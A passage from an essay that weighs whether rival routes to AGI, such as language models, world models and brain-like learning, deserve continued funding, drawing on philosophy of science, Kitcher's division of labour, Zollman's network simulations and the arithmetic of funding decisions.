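LeCun can reply, with good reason, that his approach is young and has had little money. Wiblin put AI infrastructure spending in 2026 at about $600 billion, nearly 600 times what AMI has raised, and most of that went to companies that build on language models. The formula from the discussion of "not yet" shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each approach started with a 50% chance of being able to reach AGI and that, if able, language models had a 60% chance of reaching it by now and world models had a 5% chance. The lack of AGI then lowers the chance that language models can reach it to 29%, but lowers the chance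 for world models only to 49%.

That calculation leaves out everything language models have achieved short of AGI. If those achievements are three times as probable when the method can reach AGI as when it can't, the 29% rises to about 55%, and language models are slightly ahead again. All these numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. A critic who thinks models can do well on benchmarks without general ability would put the ratio close to one instead of three.

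Byrnes's alternative is harder to judge. He expects AGI to work more like the brain, with a learning system that keeps changing throughout its life and a separate, mostly inborn system that supplies its drives. The human brain proves that some method of this kind works, but not that anyone will find it soon. The engineer Jeff Hawkins has pursued a theory of the cortex at his company Numenta since 2005, and nothing he has built rivals a language model at general tasks.

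Byrnes isn't trying to build such a system, and he doesn't expect early versions to look impressive. He thinks that once one does anything language models can't, researchers may need only 30 more person-years of work, or fewer, to reach superintelligence. If so, we should expect no visible progress until shortly before superintelligence. We should expect the same if the approach doesn't work, so the lack of visible progress is almost no evidence either way, and his case has to rest on how well he understands brains and language models.

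There are reasons to expect more warning. The first working version of a brain-like method would probably be clumsy and expensive, and researchers would probably combine it with language models to make it useful. Go programs took years to improve from good amateur to champion. Evolution also built the brain in small steps, most of which must have been useful to some animal. Byrnes replies that language models may already match the abilities those steps produced, in which case nobody would be impressed until the last few steps were in place.

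To be consistent, LeCun would have to count the missing robots and cars against AMI too, making less allowance for its age and budget as both grow. He would also have to say what he means by a language model. Today's systems learn from images, improve through reinforcement learning and use tools, and one of Alexander's readers thinks they are no longer LLMs. If every successful addition counts as a departure from the method, no result could disprove the claim that language models can't reach AGI.

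Defenders of language models are tempted to do the opposite and count every addition as still part of a language model. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that his company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. If he wants credit for whatever OpenAI builds next, he should say which changes would make it something other than a text model. He also can't dismiss world models for not having produced AGI while asking for more time for a method with hundreds of times the funding. At that level of spending, each year without continual learning is stronger evidence against language models than against AMI.

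Byrnes would have to name something that could change his mind before a brain-like system appears. A good candidate would be a language model that kept getting better at one job for a year without its developer retraining it.

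## Is an approach that will probably fail still worth pursuing?

LeCun, Byrnes and the companies that build language models can't all be right about how to reach AGI, but each could have good reason to keep working on their approach. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Whether to accept a theory depends on the evidence for it, but the decision to pursue it also depends on what researchers could learn from the work and what resources it would take. An approach can therefore have *pursuit-worthiness*, meaning that it deserves further work, even if it is probably wrong.

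*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) illustrates this with stomach ulcers. In 1980 most doctors thought excess acid caused them, often because of stress. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began investigating whether bacteria caused many ulcers instead. They had a few promising results, but the rest of the evidence was against them. Treatments based on the acid theory worked reasonably well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Marshall and Warren turned out to be right and won a Nobel Prize.

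Fleisher argues that Marshall and Warren's work was reasonable before anyone knew how it would end, partly because they could test their bacterial theory and doctors would learn something whether it passed or failed. Most testable theories are false, so testability is hardly a reason to believe a theory, but it is a good reason to work on one. Philosophers picked this case because the theory turned out to be right, but if Fleisher is right, the work would have been just as reasonable had the theory been false.

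Laudan judged whether a theory was worth pursuing by how quickly it had been solving problems. Suppose one theory has solved 100 problems in fifty years but only one in the last ten, while a newer theory has solved six, all in the last three years. A scientist could accept the older theory and work on the newer one. This test doesn't help with an approach too new to have a rate.

Lichtenstein argues in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (2021) that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is more successful today are really about which will do best later. The dispute over language models is partly about future success, since LeCun agrees that they are useful.

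Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat pursuit as an investment, weighing what researchers can expect to learn against the resources required. The safest investments are projects from which researchers will learn something important whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider either to find the Higgs boson or to rule it out, and either result would have been a major discovery. Few projects offer such a guarantee. Duerr and Fischer ask scientists to make this comparison in the same way from case to case, but don't expect them to reduce it to a calculation.

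### Progress, decline and the missing time limit

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging an approach by the direction in which it develops. He called an approach a *research programme*. It has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up, and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. Newton's laws of motion and gravity were the hard core of one programme. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet.

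In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos didn't count unexplained facts against a programme, because every programme has them. He called a programme *progressive* as long as it kept predicting new facts with some success, and *degenerating* if its supporters only explained facts after stumbling on them or after a rival programme had predicted them. By this standard, the prediction of Neptune was a major success for Newton's programme, while Vulcan was an attempt to rescue the programme with a new prediction that nobody could confirm.

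It isn't always obvious which facts count as new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it yet. By that standard, Einstein would get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for half a century. Lakatos later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, which also counts a known fact if the programme wasn't designed to explain it. Even this fits Mercury awkwardly, because Einstein had hoped to explain its orbit since 1907. But the amendment is sensible, and it applies to AI benchmarks too, where a high score is more impressive if the developers weren't preparing for that test.

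Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit, because a degenerating programme may be about to recover. But any time limit can be challenged, as Feyerabend does in *Consolations for the Specialist*, by asking "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos replied that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they admit how badly it has done, because "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him as saying that philosophers should appraise programmes without advising scientists or funders, and compares this to a police force that never arrests anyone. His original reply is much harsher. He wrote that journals should refuse papers from supporters of a degenerating programme and research foundations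 should refuse them money, so they can mostly pursue it only in private.

That gives the standard some force, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that one programme in intelligence research was degenerating. Its supporters attributed differences in average test scores between groups to environment instead of heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence from fourteen countries that average scores had risen greatly between generations. Heredity couldn't explain such large gains in so short a time, and the environmental programme that Urbach had rejected became the stronger of the two.

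Feyerabend was right that no general time limit exists, but a foundation doesn't need one. It can't fund everything, so another year of one approach means a year less of something else. If another project looks like a better use of the money, the foundation can stop paying for an approach without claiming that the approach has been refuted. It should be more patient with a new programme than with an old one, because a new programme hasn't yet had a chance to build a record. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, warned that programmes may need decades to get going.

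### Spreading the bets

Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do best if some of its members work on a theory that all of them think is less likely to be right. Suppose 100 researchers are trying to reach a goal. If all of them work on approach A, they have a 60% chance of success. If 90 work on A and ten work on approach B, A still has a 59% chance, because the last ten people would have added little, and B has a 5% chance.

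If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that both approaches fail is 0.41 × 0.95 ≈ 39%, so the community has about a 61% chance of success. Moving ten people to an approach with a 95% chance of failing has helped slightly. This result depends on when B succeeds and on whether ten people are enough to make progress on it.

| What is true of approach B | Chance of success with a 90–10 split |
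|---|---|
| 5% chance, independent of A | 61% |
| 5% chance, but only in cases where A succeeds too | 59% |
| 5% chance, all of it in cases where A fails | 64% |
| Ten people are too few, so the chance is only 1%, independent of A | 59.4% |

Putting everyone on A gives a 60% chance of success, so the split is a mistake in the second and fourth rows. Splitting helps only if B has more than about a 2.4% chance of succeeding when A has failed (1 ÷ 41). A funder choosing a second approach should therefore ask what would make the first one fail, and whether the same thing would make both fail. For example, AMI Labs hedges against the failure of language models, but not against a failure of deep learning, which its own models use.

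Researchers who want credit may spread out across approaches without anyone telling them to. If all 100 work on A, each has about a 0.6% chance of being the one who succeeds. A researcher who would have a 1% chance working alone on B does better by switching, even though B is much less likely to work. Kitcher concluded that ambition can make scientists divide their effort more sensibly than a pure concern for truth would.

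In this example, ambition alone won't keep all ten people on B. Each of them has a 0.5% chance, compared with about 0.66% for each of the 90 on A, so some will want to go back to A. A funder who wants all ten to stay has to give them another reason.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defended giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little when a second team discovers the same thing, so a system that also rewarded the second team would attract too many people to the weaker approach. Fleisher, in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that improving the division of effort is a good reason for an individual to take up an improbable theory. On his view, a researcher can choose a theory partly because almost everyone else has chosen a different one.

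### Can researchers share results too quickly?

Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how communication affects this division of effort. In his 2007 model, each scientist is like a doctor who repeatedly chooses between an established treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently seems better, sees how the patients do, and shares the results with certain colleagues. All of them then update their opinions with Bayes' rule.

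Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 60%. In a first trial on ten patients, the new treatment will still cure four or fewer about 17% of the time. If every doctor hears about an unlucky trial at once, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If only a few colleagues hear, doctors elsewhere keep trying the new treatment and may get results that correct the early ones.

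In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone heard everyone's results agreed sooner than communities with fewer links, but settled on the worse option more often. In a 2010 paper he suggested that ulcer research had gone wrong in this way. After the 1954 study, which was widely read and apparently thorough, doctors largely gave up on bacteria as a cause. He also found that either limited communication or stubborn scientists could keep a community from agreeing too soon, but that a community with both could take far too long to agree.

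Later work has made the finding look less general. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that extra communication did noticeable harm only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few scientists, little data in each round and a very small difference between the options. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues used a different kind of model, in which scientists exchange arguments and criticisms, and found that well-connected communities did better.

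These results are a weak case for keeping scientists from talking to each other, which would also slow the spread of good ideas. The harm in Zollman's model happens because everyone stops testing the new option. A funder can prevent that by paying a few people to keep testing it while everyone still shares results.

### Paying to find out

An approach that isn't worth developing may still be worth testing. Suppose an approach has a 10% chance of working, would cost £10 million to develop, and would be worth £50 million if it worked. Developing it straight away would lose £5 million on average, since 10% of £50 million is £5 million. Suppose also that a £500,000 experiment would show for certain whether it works. Nine times out of ten, the developer would stop after the experiment and lose £500,000. The tenth time, development would bring a profit of £40 million before subtracting the cost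 of the experiment, so the average gain is 0.1 × £40 million − £0.5 million = £3.5 million.

Real experiments sometimes give the wrong result. If a workable approach passes 90% of the time and an unworkable one 20% of the time, the average gain falls to £1.3 million, and the experiment is still worth doing. But if an unworkable approach passes half the time, a pass raises the chance that the approach works only to about 17%, which isn't enough to justify spending £10 million. The experiment would then be a waste of money, because information is worth paying for only if some result would change what you do, and the developer would stop whatever the result.

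The order of the tests matters too. Suppose an approach has to pass two tests, each with a 50% chance, and one costs £100,000 and the other £5 million. Running the cheap test first costs £2.6 million on average, because half the time the expensive one isn't needed. Running the expensive test first costs £5.05 million on average. When the chances differ, it is best to start with the test that has the highest chance of failure per pound.

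By this reasoning, Szilard's £2,000 search for a chain reaction would have been well worth the money, since it might have led to a new source of energy. Marshall's test on himself in 1984 cost even less. He drank a broth of the bacteria he suspected of causing ulcers and developed an inflamed stomach but not an ulcer, so doctors still needed proper trials of antibiotics.

### When to stop

Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue, because stopping won't bring it back. People find this hard to accept. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent 90% of the budget for a new plane when a rival brought out a better one. In this group, 85% chose to spend the rest and finish the plane. In another group, which was not told of any earlier spending, only 17% chose to spend the same final amount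 on such a plane.

Past spending matters indirectly. It may have paid for equipment and training that make the project cheaper to finish. The work it funded also provides evidence about the approach. Forty years of work on Cyc, for example, taught us something about writing common sense by hand that nobody knew in 1984. It is a mistake, though, to treat the amount spent as a reason to spend more. People can also make the opposite mistake and give up on a project that needs only a little more money because they are ashamed of what it has cost.

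Deciding in advance what would count as failure makes it easier to be honest about a project's progress. George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, wanted researchers to name their project's "mid-term and final exams" in every proposal. A milestone is useful if a workable approach will probably reach it and an unworkable one probably won't.

Suppose a workable approach has an 80% chance of reaching a milestone on time and an unworkable one has a 10% chance. If an approach starts with a 50% chance of being workable, missing the milestone lowers that chance to 18%, and reaching it raises the chance to 89%. A milestone such as "publish encouraging results" is much less useful. If 95% of workable approaches and 90% of unworkable ones would reach it, doing so raises the chance only to 51%.

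The researchers should also write down what resources they expect to have. Otherwise they can blame any missed milestone on having too few people or slow computers. Suppose they say beforehand that the milestone needs ten people and a certain computer for two years. If they get both and still miss it, they can't blame a lack of resources. If they don't get them, missing the milestone is only weak evidence against the approach.

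Finally, they should say what will happen if they miss it. A funder could close the project, but in the example above that would end one workable approach in five. It could instead cut the team to two people, or pay only for work on the part that failed. It could also close the project and name a development that would justify reopening it, such as a new instrument or a large fall in the cost of computing. Nesov's conditions for becoming more pessimistic about AI are a start on such a plan.

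### Sleeping beauties

People who oppose stopping often point to work that everyone ignored for decades. Researchers who study citations call such papers *sleeping beauties*. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched about 22 million papers for them. For each paper, they drew a straight line from the number of citations in its first year to the number in its best year. Then they added up how far citations fell below that line each year, giving less weight to years with more citations.

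A paper that gets no citations until its tenth year, and then gets 20, scores 90. If the 20 citations come in its fiftieth year instead, it scores 490. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero.

One high-scoring paper is a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, whose citations, by this measure, began to rise sharply in 1994. Another, from 1958, gives a recipe for making graphite oxide that many chemists adopted after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004.

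Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are not anomalies. The scores run continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no natural cutoff, so how common late recognition is depends on the definition. Under a strict definition it is very rare. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield reported in 2004 that of about 450,000 papers published in 1980, only about 60, or a little over 1 in 10,000, had been neglected at first and heavily cited later.

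Even if one neglected paper in 5,000 later became widely cited, giving each of them a $100,000 grant would cost $500 million per success. The grants would often be unnecessary, too. The graphite oxide recipe sat in a library for decades at almost no cost, and chemists could still find it when they needed it. Sleeping beauties, as these late-cited papers are called, are a good argument for publishing results, including failures, and keeping them easy to find, but a much weaker one for funding further work while nobody has a use for it. Citations also measure attention, so a paper's late popularity doesn't prove that its approach would have succeeded earlier with more money.

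### Does an appeal to undiscovered ideas make an approach immune to criticism?

If a defender can always say that the missing idea may still turn up, no failure seems able to count against the approach. McCarthy's reply to Dreyfus had this problem. The objection is fair when the defender has no other argument. An undiscovered idea could make nearly any approach work, including the rivals, so that possibility is no reason to prefer this one. In Lakatos's terms, a defender who relies on it protects the programme without predicting anything new.

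But critics can accept that an approach might succeed and still object to the work. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) treat a pursuit as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and researchers can be criticized when they break those norms. A critic of logic-based AI could show that its supporters keep avoiding an obvious question, such as why their last three predictions failed, or that they have no plan for finding the idea they say is missing. Either would justify criticism, even if logic-based AI might still produce common sense.

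A defender of an approach can make an appeal to future ideas respectable by being specific. In 1965, "someone may find a way to train hidden layers" was a much better defence of neural networks than "someone may think of something", because other people could tell which part was missing and what it had to do. They could then look for it, report that they had failed, and become more doubtful as the failures mounted. But if the new idea would replace the approach instead of completing it, the chance of finding that idea is a reason to fund other work.

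Someone who believes that important ideas are still undiscovered has a reason to set aside part of a budget for proposals that don't fit any existing approach, much as a forecaster assigns some probability to a catch-all hypothesis. Supporters of an approach that has stopped producing results should have to compete for that money with people who have something new to try.
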